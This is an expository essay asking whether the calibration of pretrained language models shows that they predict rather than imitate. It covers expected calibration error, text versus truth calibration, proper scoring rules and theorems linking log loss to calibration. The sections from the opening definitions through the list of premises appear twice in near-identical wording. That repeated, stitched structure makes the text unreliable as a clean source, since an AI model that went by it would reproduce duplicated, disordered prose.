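# Does the calibration of pretrained language models show that they predict rather than imitate?

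## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A language model is calibrated to the extent that the probabilities it gives match how often the corresponding outcomes occur. If a model gives 70% to each of a thousand answers and about 700 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Models trained only to predict text often do well on this test, while people usually do badly when asked how sure they are. Some writers conclude from this contrast that training must have shaped the models to predict text rather than to imitate the people who wrote it. They reason that a model that copied people ought to share their miscalibration, and these models apparently do not.

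Researchers use "predict" and "imitate" in different ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported that pretrained models were well calibrated but also called pretraining "a form of human imitation". Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, classed GPTs as predictors rather than imitators. Some of the disagreement is about terms, so the definitions come first.

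### What a base model gives probabilities to

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris", some on words such as "a" or "located", and a little on almost every other token. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

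In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to reduce the log loss (also called cross-entropy). The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as density estimation, the statistical problem of fitting a probability distribution to a sample.

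The chat systems that most people use are post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions or to please raters. A base model continues a document, so it may follow a question with another question, as in a list of exam questions. A post-trained model, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes it, follows a chat format in which it plays an assistant, and it often opens with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure". One common post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that a separate model of human preferences scores highly. The claim about prediction and imitation concerns base models, because this objective differs from log loss on text and does not require token probabilities to remain estimates of what comes next.

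We can measure a model's confidence in several ways. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, so we can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that open questions are harder because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. They sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. We can also ask the model to write a figure such as "80%". This stated confidence may differ from both of the other measures.

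### Measuring calibration

Calibration is usually illustrated with rain forecasts. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Dawid, describe requirements of increasing strictness. The first is that a forecaster's average forecast equals the overall share of rainy days. The second is that the two match on days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. Dawid's own requirement is that, for every value *t*, it rains on about a fraction *t* of the days when the forecast was *t*. "Calibration" without qualification means this strict version, although some mathematical results about language models establish only a weaker one.

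For a system that picks one answer among several, Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the usual form of the definition:

P(top answer is correct | probability of top answer = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

Suppose a base model answers 400 quiz questions and its top answers fall into three groups. The numbers are invented.

| Probability given | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
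|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 56 | 56% | 6 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 5 points |

The model is overconfident at 70% and 90% and slightly underconfident at 50%. A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions that were right against the probability the model gave them, with one point for each group, or bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents.

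The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average probability given|

For the table, this is (100 × 0.06 + 100 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.05) ÷ 400, or 0.065. Because the formula takes absolute values, underconfidence in one bin cannot cancel overconfidence in another. They do partly cancel in the overall averages, where the model's confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 71.5%, a difference of 3.5 points.

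Small differences between ECE figures from separate papers mean little, because ECE depends on how it is calculated. If an analyst merges the 50% and 70% bins, the merged bin holds 200 answers with an average confidence of 60%, of which 116, or 58%, are right. The ECE drops to 0.035, though no answer has changed. *V-ECE* (2026) also lists upward bias among the estimator's faults. Small bins scatter by chance, and absolute values count that scatter as error. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that gives 70% confidence to ten answers gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Papers also use different versions of ECE. The textbook version uses bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant.

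A model can also have a low ECE when its predictions say almost nothing about individual cases. Pavlovic gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a classifier that answers "cat, 70%" every time. Its ECE is zero even though it doesn't use the pictures. It lacks refinement, the separation of likely from unlikely outcomes. dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, makes the same point with two people forecasting a fair coin. One always gives 50%, and the other always gives 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster's predictions are more useful. The Brier score and log loss both penalise poor refinement as well as poor calibration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for something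 that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 0.6 for something that does not happen scores 0.36.

### Calibrated to the text, or to the truth?

Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes, and a language model's outcomes can be defined in two ways. Text calibration compares the model's probabilities with the words that come next in human-written text, while truth calibration compares them with the correct answers. Pretraining scores a model only against the text.

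Questions about popular misconceptions separate prediction from imitation. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely and tested the language models of the day on them. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which they count as false. They call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high likelihood given the text the model learned from.

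In a hypothetical example, if 80% of the texts that raise the question go on to mention arthritis, a model that gives arthritis a probability of 80% is perfectly text-calibrated. If the model also gives 80% to each of a hundred equally popular misconceptions, the texts will repeat the misconception in about eighty cases, though all hundred are false. The same probabilities therefore have a calibration gap of zero when measured against the texts and 80 percentage points when measured against the facts.

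On such questions, fitting the text more closely can make a model's answers less accurate. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of increasing size what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass and reflections, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. They wrote their questions to catch this weakness and filtered some of them against GPT-3, so the example shows that the two kinds of calibration can differ, but not how often they do.

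For much text, a model that predicts the document well also predicts the truth well. In a quiz with printed answers, for example, the token after "Answer:" is nearly always the correct letter. This makes it easy to measure a model's calibration about the text and report it as calibration about the truth. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'".

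### The inference in premises

In this report, a predictor is a system whose probabilities are those that lower predictive loss, given the information it has. An imitator is a system that reproduces human output or judgement.

1. Log loss rewards calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues give the intuition with a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its loss, so training that minimises the loss should find that improvement. The mathematics of log loss bears on this premise.
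2. Human judgement is miscalibrated, mostly towards overconfidence. Studies of people bear on this, above all any that give people the model's own task of guessing the next word.
3. Base models are calibrated. Measurements on base models bear on this, including the ones where calibration fails.
4. A system that reproduced human judgement would reproduce its miscalibration. Proponents tend to leave this premise unstated. Explicit models of what an imitator would do bear on it, and so does stated confidence, since a model that writes "I'm 90% sure" is producing the very kind of judgement that people get wrong.

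Therefore, base models are better described as predictors than as imitators.

Experiments that change the training objective help test the link between the first and third premises. If a model loses its calibration when developers train it on an objective other than log loss, it becomes much more likely that log loss caused the calibration.

The premises do not all concern the same kind of calibration, and I think most of the difficulty sits there.

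## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

The calibration of a language model is the match between the probabilities it gives and how often the corresponding outcomes occur. If a model gives 70% to each of a thousand answers and about 700 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Models trained only to predict text are often well calibrated, while people are usually poorly calibrated when asked how sure they are. Some writers conclude from this difference that training must have shaped these models to predict text rather than to imitate the people who wrote it. They argue that a model that imitated people ought to share their miscalibration, which these models apparently do not.

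Researchers do not all use "predict" and "imitate" in the same way. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported good calibration in pretrained models and also called pretraining "a form of human imitation". Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, treated prediction and imitation as different things. Some of the disagreement is about terms, so this section defines them first.

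### What a base model gives probabilities to

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and their probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris", some on words such as "a" or "located", and a little on almost everything else. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

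In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to reduce the log loss, also called cross-entropy. The log loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining as density estimation, the statistical problem of fitting a probability distribution to a sample.

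The chat systems that most people use are post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions or please raters. A base model continues a document, so it may follow a question with another question, as in a list of exam questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a post-trained model as following a chat format in which it plays an assistant and usually opens with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure". One common post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that a separate model of human preferences scores highly. This objective differs from log loss on text and doesn't require the token probabilities to remain estimates of what comes next. The claim about prediction and imitation is therefore about base models.

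Experimenters can measure a model's confidence in three ways. In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, so they can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that open questions are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. They sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. Experimenters can also ask the model to write down a figure such as "80%". This stated confidence may differ from both the token probabilities and the sampled shares.

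### Measuring calibration

Calibration is usually illustrated with rain forecasts. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Dawid, describe requirements of increasing strictness. A weak requirement is that a forecaster's average forecast equal the overall share of rainy days, or that the two agree on days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. Dawid's own requirement is that, for every value *t*, it rains on about a fraction *t* of the days when the forecast was *t*. "Calibration" without qualification means this strict version, although some mathematical results about language models establish only a weaker one.

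For a system that picks one answer among several, Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the usual definition, which in words and symbols is:

P(top answer is correct | probability of top answer = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

Suppose a base model answers 400 quiz questions and its top answers fall into three groups. The numbers are invented.

| Probability given | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
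|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 56 | 56% | 6 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 5 points |

The model is overconfident at 70% and 90% and somewhat underconfident at 50%. A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions that were right against the probability the model gave them, with one point for each group, or bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the diagram does not show how many predictions lie behind each point.

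The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average probability given|

For the table this is (100 × 0.06 + 100 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.05) ÷ 400, or 0.065. The formula takes absolute values, so underconfidence in one bin cannot cancel overconfidence in another. They do partly cancel in the overall averages, where the model's confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 71.5%, a difference of only 3.5 points.

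ECE depends partly on how the answers are binned. If an analyst merges the 50% and 70% bins, the merged bin holds 200 answers with an average confidence of 60% and 116 right answers, which is 58%. The ECE drops to 0.035, although the answers are the same. *V-ECE* (2026) also lists upward bias among the estimator's faults. Accuracy in small bins varies by chance, and ECE counts that variation as error because it takes absolute values. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that gives 70% to ten answers gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Papers also compute ECE differently. The textbook version uses bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant. Small differences between ECE figures from separate papers therefore mean little.

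A model can also have a low ECE while knowing almost nothing. Pavlovic gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a classifier that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero even though it ignores the pictures. It lacks refinement, the separation of likely from unlikely outcomes. *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) makes the same point with two people forecasting a fair coin. One always gives 50%, and the other always gives 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is useful. The Brier score and log loss penalise both poor calibration and poor refinement. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for something that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 0.6 for something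 that does not happen scores 0.36.

### Calibrated to the text, or to the truth?

Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes, and a language model's probabilities can be compared with two kinds of outcome. Text calibration compares them with how human-written text continues, and truth calibration compares them with which answer is correct. Pretraining scores a model only on how the text continues.

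Questions about popular misconceptions can help distinguish prediction from imitation. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely and tested the language models of the day on them. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which they count as false. They call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training text.

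If 80% of the texts that raise the question went on to mention arthritis (an invented figure), a model that gave arthritis a probability of 80% would be perfectly text-calibrated. If it did the same for a hundred equally popular misconceptions, the texts would contain the misconception about eighty times, but it would never be true. The model's calibration error would be zero measured against the texts and 80 percentage points measured against the facts.

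On such questions, a closer fit to the text can make a model's answers worse. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of increasing size what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass and reflections, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The researchers wrote their questions to catch this weakness and filtered some of them against GPT-3, so the example shows that the two kinds of calibration can diverge, but not how often they do.

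For a good deal of text, predicting the document and predicting the truth coincide. In a quiz with printed answers, the token after "Answer:" is nearly always the correct letter, so a model that predicts the document well also predicts the truth well. That makes it easy to measure one kind of calibration and report the other. Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not separate the truth from "what humans say".

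### The inference in premises

Here, a predictor is a system that assigns the probabilities that lower predictive loss, given what it knows. An imitator is a system that reproduces human output or judgement.

1. Log loss rewards calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues give the intuition with a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its loss, so training that minimises the loss should find that improvement. The mathematics of log loss bears on this premise.
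2. Human judgement is miscalibrated, mostly towards overconfidence. Studies of people bear on this, above all any that give people the model's own task of guessing the next word.
3. Base models are calibrated. Measurements on base models bear on this, including the ones where calibration fails.
4. A system that reproduced human judgement would reproduce its miscalibration. This premise often goes unstated. Explicit models of what an imitator would do bear on it, and so does stated confidence, since a model that writes "I'm 90% sure" is producing the very kind of judgement that people get wrong.

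Therefore, base models are better described as predictors than as imitators.

Experiments that change the training objective can help test whether log loss causes the calibration that researchers measure. If a model loses its calibration when developers train it on a different objective, log loss becomes a much more plausible cause.

The premises do not all concern the same kind of calibration, which causes much of the difficulty. Log loss rewards calibration to text. Studies of overconfidence compare people's confidence with the facts, and measurements on base models mostly use an answer key. Someone who accepts all four premises still has to explain how training on text produces calibration about the world.

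This gap came up in a November 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum. dynomight had asked the post-trained GPT-4 to write down probabilities for 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold and had found it overconfident. A commenter replied that base models are perfectly calibrated, at least in some cases. dynomight found this intuitive, because log loss calibrates the tokens and the percentages come out calibrated too. Another commenter, Sune, did not find it intuitive. Sune could see why the count might be calibrated if one had a model continue a story many times and counted the endings in which the event happens, but thought that the numbers a model writes should be only as good as the numbers people write. A third commenter, justinpombrio, added that if people always rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a base model would round too. People are badly calibrated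 and the base model mimics people, justinpombrio wrote, "so why is it well calibrated?"

Part of the puzzle comes from confusing the probabilities a model assigns to answers with the percentages it writes. The GPT-4 chart that another participant linked, and that Kalai and colleagues reprint, plots the probabilities of the answer letters A to D. The base model had written no percentages, so habits of rounding don't matter here. But justinpombrio's main objection, that calibration relative to text does not imply calibration about the facts, still stands. The puzzle and the inference also rest on nearly the same statements. The commenter keeps the idea that the model mimics people and finds its calibration strange, whereas the proponent of the inference accepts the calibration and rejects that idea.

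### Three readings of the conclusion

Calling a base model a predictor, or saying that training has optimised it for prediction, can mean several things. One is that training has lowered the model's loss, which describes the model's history. Another is that the model, when it runs, computes good predictions from the text it is given. A third is that the model itself aims at low loss, as a competitor aims at a high score.

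People often slide between these readings. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the essay argues that the training task is a prediction task and then concludes that the models are predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* separates the levels by analogy with evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. For an example from inside a model, the essay uses an Anthropic study of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The study found that Claude represents features of the task as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to make comparisons. This computation yields a prediction, but nothing in the description requires the model to have a goal of predicting well.

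Calibration bears only modestly on the historical reading, because developers can already see the loss fall during training without a reliability diagram. Text calibration also means that simply relabelling the probabilities, such as changing every 70% to 60%, would not lower the loss further. It gives some support to the claim that the model computes good predictions, but that claim needs evidence of refinement as well, because the classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is calibrated too.

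Calibration cannot show whether a model aims at low loss. It measures how well a list of probabilities matches a list of outcomes, so any mechanism that produces the same probabilities gets the same score. An engineer can improve an overconfident classifier's calibration by changing each 70% to 60% by hand, and nobody would conclude that the classifier had acquired a goal. Evidence of an aim would have to come from something else, such as a model steering its own text towards easily predictable continuations in order to be right more often.

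## Why minimising log loss produces calibrated probabilities

The inference starts from the premise that log loss rewards calibration, and much of this premise is provable. The argument for calibrated base models also requires that training finds every improvement that log loss would reward, which nobody has proved.

### Why the true frequency gives the lowest loss

Suppose a model gives 70% to its answer on each of many questions and gets 60% of them right. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each question as a yes-or-no event, "the answer is right". The log loss is then −ln 0.7, or 0.357, on each right answer and −ln 0.3, or 1.204, on each wrong one. The average is

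0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696 nats per question,

where a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms. If the model had given 60%, the average would have been 0.673. The overconfidence costs 0.023 nats per question, and even giving 50% every time would have been slightly cheaper, at 0.693.

A forecast of 60% gives the lowest expected loss here. If an event happens with frequency *q* and the model gives it probability *v*, the expected loss is −*q* ln *v* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *v*). Its slope is (*v* − *q*) / (*v*(1 − *v*)), which is negative when *v* is below *q* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at *v* = *q*. Log loss is called a proper scoring rule, or proper loss, because it has this property. The Brier score is also proper, and averages 0.25 for the 70% forecasts and 0.24 for 60%. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute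 difference between the probability and the outcome, it would average 0.48 for a forecast of 60% and only 0.40 for 100%, so training would make the model overconfident.

For more than two outcomes, the same result follows from an identity that *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) sets out:

cross-entropy(*p*, *q*) = entropy(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

*p* is the distribution the text comes from and *q* is the model's distribution. The entropy is the uncertainty in the text, which no model can reduce. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from using *q* in place of *p*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The 0.023 nats in the example are the KL divergence between a 60% frequency and a 70% forecast: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3).

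Some papers infer calibration directly from this identity. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that minimising cross-entropy amounts to matching the data distribution, so pretraining naturally promotes calibration when the data represent the task well. This holds for a model that reaches the minimum, because the text's distribution is perfectly calibrated to the text. But Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. An explanation of calibration in real models has to work for models well short of the minimum.

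### The calibration part of the loss is small

The expected loss under a proper scoring rule splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) traces this split to Sanders, who introduced it for the Brier score in 1963, and to Bröcker, who extended it to proper scoring rules in general in 2009. For log loss, we group the predictions by the probability given. In each group, the calibration part is the KL divergence between the share that came true and the probability given, and the refinement part is the entropy of that share. These are the figures for the 400 invented quiz answers in the previous section:

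| Probability given | Share right | Calibration part | Refinement part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.007 | 0.686 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.023 | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.012 | 0.423 | 0.435 |
| All 400 | 71.5% | 0.014 | 0.551 | 0.565 |

Changing the model's 50%, 70% and 90% to 56%, 60% and 85% would remove the calibration part. The refinement part would stay the same, because the questions would still be in the same three groups. Lowering the refinement part would require more information about individual questions.

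Miscalibration accounts for only about a fortieth of this model's loss, even though its confidence is off by five to ten points in every group. The added loss grows roughly with the square of the error. At a true frequency of 60%, an error of ten points adds 0.023 nats and an error of one point adds about 0.0002. Correcting large errors therefore reduces the loss noticeably but correcting small ones barely changes it, so minimising log loss can be expected to produce approximate calibration at most.

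### The rescaling argument

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that does not need the model to be near the overall minimum. They treat a base model as a probability distribution p̂ over whole strings of text and write *p* for the distribution of the training text. They then take the set *A* of all strings to which the model gives more than a certain threshold probability. The threshold is one divided by the number of plausible but erroneous strings, a choice that matters for their bound on error rates but not for this argument. Their measure of miscalibration is

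δ = |p̂(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|,

the gap between how often the model would produce a string from *A* and how often the training text contains one. The argument, with the intermediate algebra filled in, has four steps.

1. Multiply the probability of every string in *A* by a factor *s* and leave the other strings alone. The probabilities now add up to 1 + (*s* − 1)p̂(*A*), so divide them all by that total.
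2. The multiplication changes the expected loss by −*p*(*A*) ln *s*, because it helps only when the text contains a string from *A*. The division changes it by + ln(1 + (*s* − 1)p̂(*A*)), because it affects every string.
3. At *s* = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the first term has slope −*p*(*A*) and the second has slope p̂(*A*). The loss as a whole has slope p̂(*A*) − *p*(*A*), and the size of that slope is δ.
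4. If δ is not zero, a small change of *s* in one direction lowers the loss. The model was therefore not at a local minimum, and training missed an improvement.

Suppose the model gives *A* a total probability of 0.7 and the text contains strings from *A* 60% of the time. The slope is 0.1, so *s* should go down. The best value is 0.643, which brings the model's total for *A* to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.023 nats, as before.

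The δ in this argument measures text calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor could estimate it by comparing samples of training text with samples of the model's output, without checking any facts. The measure is weak because it concerns a single threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidence. A model that spread its probability evenly over all strings would have a δ of zero, since no string would exceed the threshold.

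The derivation proves that a miscalibrated model could be improved, but not that training will improve it. Kalai and colleagues expect local optimisation to find the improvement if the model is powerful enough to represent the rescaling.

### Local loss optimality

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example showing that the condition about what a model can represent is essential. Half of the cases belong to class 0, with a measurement *x* spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when *x* is below −1, one half when *x* is between −1 and 1, and 1 when *x* is above 1. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps.

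The curve with the lowest log loss reaches about 81% at *x* = 1. Just below that point, the model gives a probability of nearly 81% to something that happens half the time, and just above it, slightly more than 81% to something that always happens. Logistic regression can also represent a flat line at 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, but minimising log loss selects the miscalibrated S-curve because its loss is lower.

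Relabelling the S-curve's outputs could still improve it, for example by changing every probability between 19% and 81% to 50%, but logistic regression cannot represent that change. Błasiok and colleagues build their theory on this observation, proving that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where the true probability is the unique best forecast. In a calibrated model, events given probability *v* happen with frequency *v*, so replacing *v* with another probability cannot lower the expected loss. In a miscalibrated model, replacing each *v* with the actual frequency of those events does lower it. Either model may be far from the best possible predictor.

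This exact version allows any relabelling, including wildly irregular ones that a neural network could not be expected to learn. The main theorem therefore allows only gradual adjustments. For log loss, an adjustment acts on the log-odds, ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)). It may shift them by at most 4, and the size of the shift may not change faster than the log-odds themselves. Let *g* be the most that any such adjustment could lower the loss, and let *c* be the calibration error on a smooth measure that does not use bins. Then

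2*c*² ≤ *g* ≤ 4*c*.

A model that gives 70% and is right 60% of the time has *c* = 0.1, so by the theorem, the available saving is between 0.02 and 0.4 nats. The actual saving is 0.023 nats, close to the lower limit. Conversely, if no gradual adjustment could save more than 0.0002 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A model in or near this state is locally loss-optimal.

Błasiok and colleagues offer three reasons to expect this of large neural networks. First, a few extra layers could compute a gradual adjustment, so if one would noticeably lower the loss on new data, the builders of a leading network would probably have added layers and trained again. Second, they prove a result about an idealised training method that minimises the loss plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity. If every such adjustment adds at most one unit, none can lower the trained network's loss by more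 than λ, and under squared loss the calibration error is then at most √λ. Real training does not explicitly apply such a penalty, although many theorists suspect that it behaves as if it did. Third, they conjecture that ordinary training would find such a simple update by itself, but they call this "informal and speculative".

### From single tokens to whole answers

These results concern yes-or-no outcomes. They apply fairly well to multiple-choice answers, because each answer is a single token. For open questions, log loss still depends on the exact wording, so Nakkiran and colleagues have to extend the theory to their groups of answers with the same meaning. A collapsing function, B, assigns each written answer to one of these groups, called classes, and the model's probability for a class is the sum of its probabilities for all the strings in it.

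Suppose three phrasings of a model's favoured answer have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and all other answers share the remaining 0.3. The model's confidence in the favoured answer is the sum of the three, 0.7. If the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, it can multiply the probability of every phrasing of the favoured answer by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The three phrasings then have probabilities of about 0.34, 0.17 and 0.09, and the confidence is 0.6. This is the same adjustment as in the rescaling argument, with *A* now the set of all ways of writing the favoured answer.

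Their Theorem 7 states that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes of B if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, even if the size of the adjustment depends on the confidence. The proof uses the slope of the loss. Slightly raising the log-probability of the model's most likely class changes the expected loss at a rate equal to the model's confidence minus how often that class is correct. If no adjustment helps, this difference must average zero at every level of confidence, which is the definition of calibration. Conversely, if the slope is zero in every direction, no larger adjustment can help, because the loss is convex. The theorem holds for any collapsing function and any distribution of questions and answers. A more general version covers models that are only approximately calibrated.

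The adjustment is easy to describe for whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To make a "Paris" answer less likely overall, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. Theorem 10 shows how. The new probability of each token is proportional to the old one multiplied by

1 + (*r* − 1) × *h*,

where *r* is the factor for the whole class (0.643 in the example) and *h* is the probability that the answer will end up in the favoured class if the model writes that token next. If the first token is "Paris", *h* is close to 1 and the multiplier is 0.643. If it is "Rome", *h* is close to 0 and the multiplier is 1. If it is "The", which commits the model to nothing, *h* might still be 0.7, which makes the multiplier 0.75.

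The formula is simple if the model has access to *h*, which requires it to predict its own answer but not to identify the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated over meanings when it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers would be distributed. They test this by training a small add-on to the model to output that distribution directly. The test doesn't require an answer key, so they can predict whether a model is calibrated before anyone marks its answers.

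The condition is plausible for a question about a capital city. It is much less plausible for a long calculation, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has done the work. The theory therefore does not predict calibration for answers reached by step-by-step reasoning.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The full argument from log loss to calibrated answers has four parts.

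| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment to its confidence lowers the loss | Proved (Theorem 7) |
| The adjustments are simple to compute for a model that can foresee its own answers | Proved (Theorem 10), but only for computing them, not for learning them |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Assumed |
| The same is true on each test set taken separately | Assumed |

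Most of the doubt is about the third claim. Nakkiran and colleagues state it informally and cite partial support, a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and others. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the network with the lowest loss in a family of slightly larger networks can't be improved much by any of those adjustments. Actual training doesn't find that network, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The claim is still a fairly modest assumption, because a model can satisfy it while being ignorant of most subjects, provided that it has no easy way of lowering its loss.

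The assumption also cannot hold for calibration of the whole distribution over answers, which would require so many possible adjustments that no model could learn them all from a realistic amount of data. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect models to have this kind of calibration, and the results above concern only confidence in the favoured answer.

The fourth claim matters because errors can cancel. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right on 60% of trivia questions and 80% of arithmetic questions, with equal numbers of each. It is calibrated on the mixture but not on either subject. Low loss on pretraining text as a whole therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on a particular quiz. To be calibrated on both subjects, the model must also be unable to lower its loss by adjusting its confidence according to the subject. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is likely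 for their test sets, which are easy to tell apart, as long as the questions resemble material in the pretraining text.

The theorems concern calibration to whatever answers the text contains. They therefore support the premise that log loss rewards text calibration, but they extend to truth calibration only where the text is reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues so expect *TruthfulQA*, which features popular misconceptions, to be an exception.

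### Overconfident image classifiers

Training on log loss has produced badly calibrated models, which suggests that minimising it isn't enough to make every network calibrated. In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the 2017 paper also found that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated and that miscalibration could grow even as classification error fell.

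The usual explanation is overfitting. Developers trained those classifiers on small datasets until the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly. Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly but gets 5% of new images wrong. If it raises its confidence from 99% to 99.9% on every image, its loss on the training images falls from 0.010 to 0.001. Its loss on new images, counting only whether each answer is right, rises from 0.240 to 0.346, because each mistake adds more to the loss. A confidence of 95% would minimise the loss on new images, at 0.199.

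*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) supports this account, finding that networks were often very well calibrated on their own training data throughout training. The difference in calibration error between training data and new data was no larger than the ordinary gap in performance between the two. The paper also notes that a network large enough to fit all its training data becomes certain of every answer if it is trained on log loss indefinitely. Its ECE on new data then approaches its error rate, which would be 0.05 in the example. On this account, log loss rewarded calibration only on the images used to compute it.

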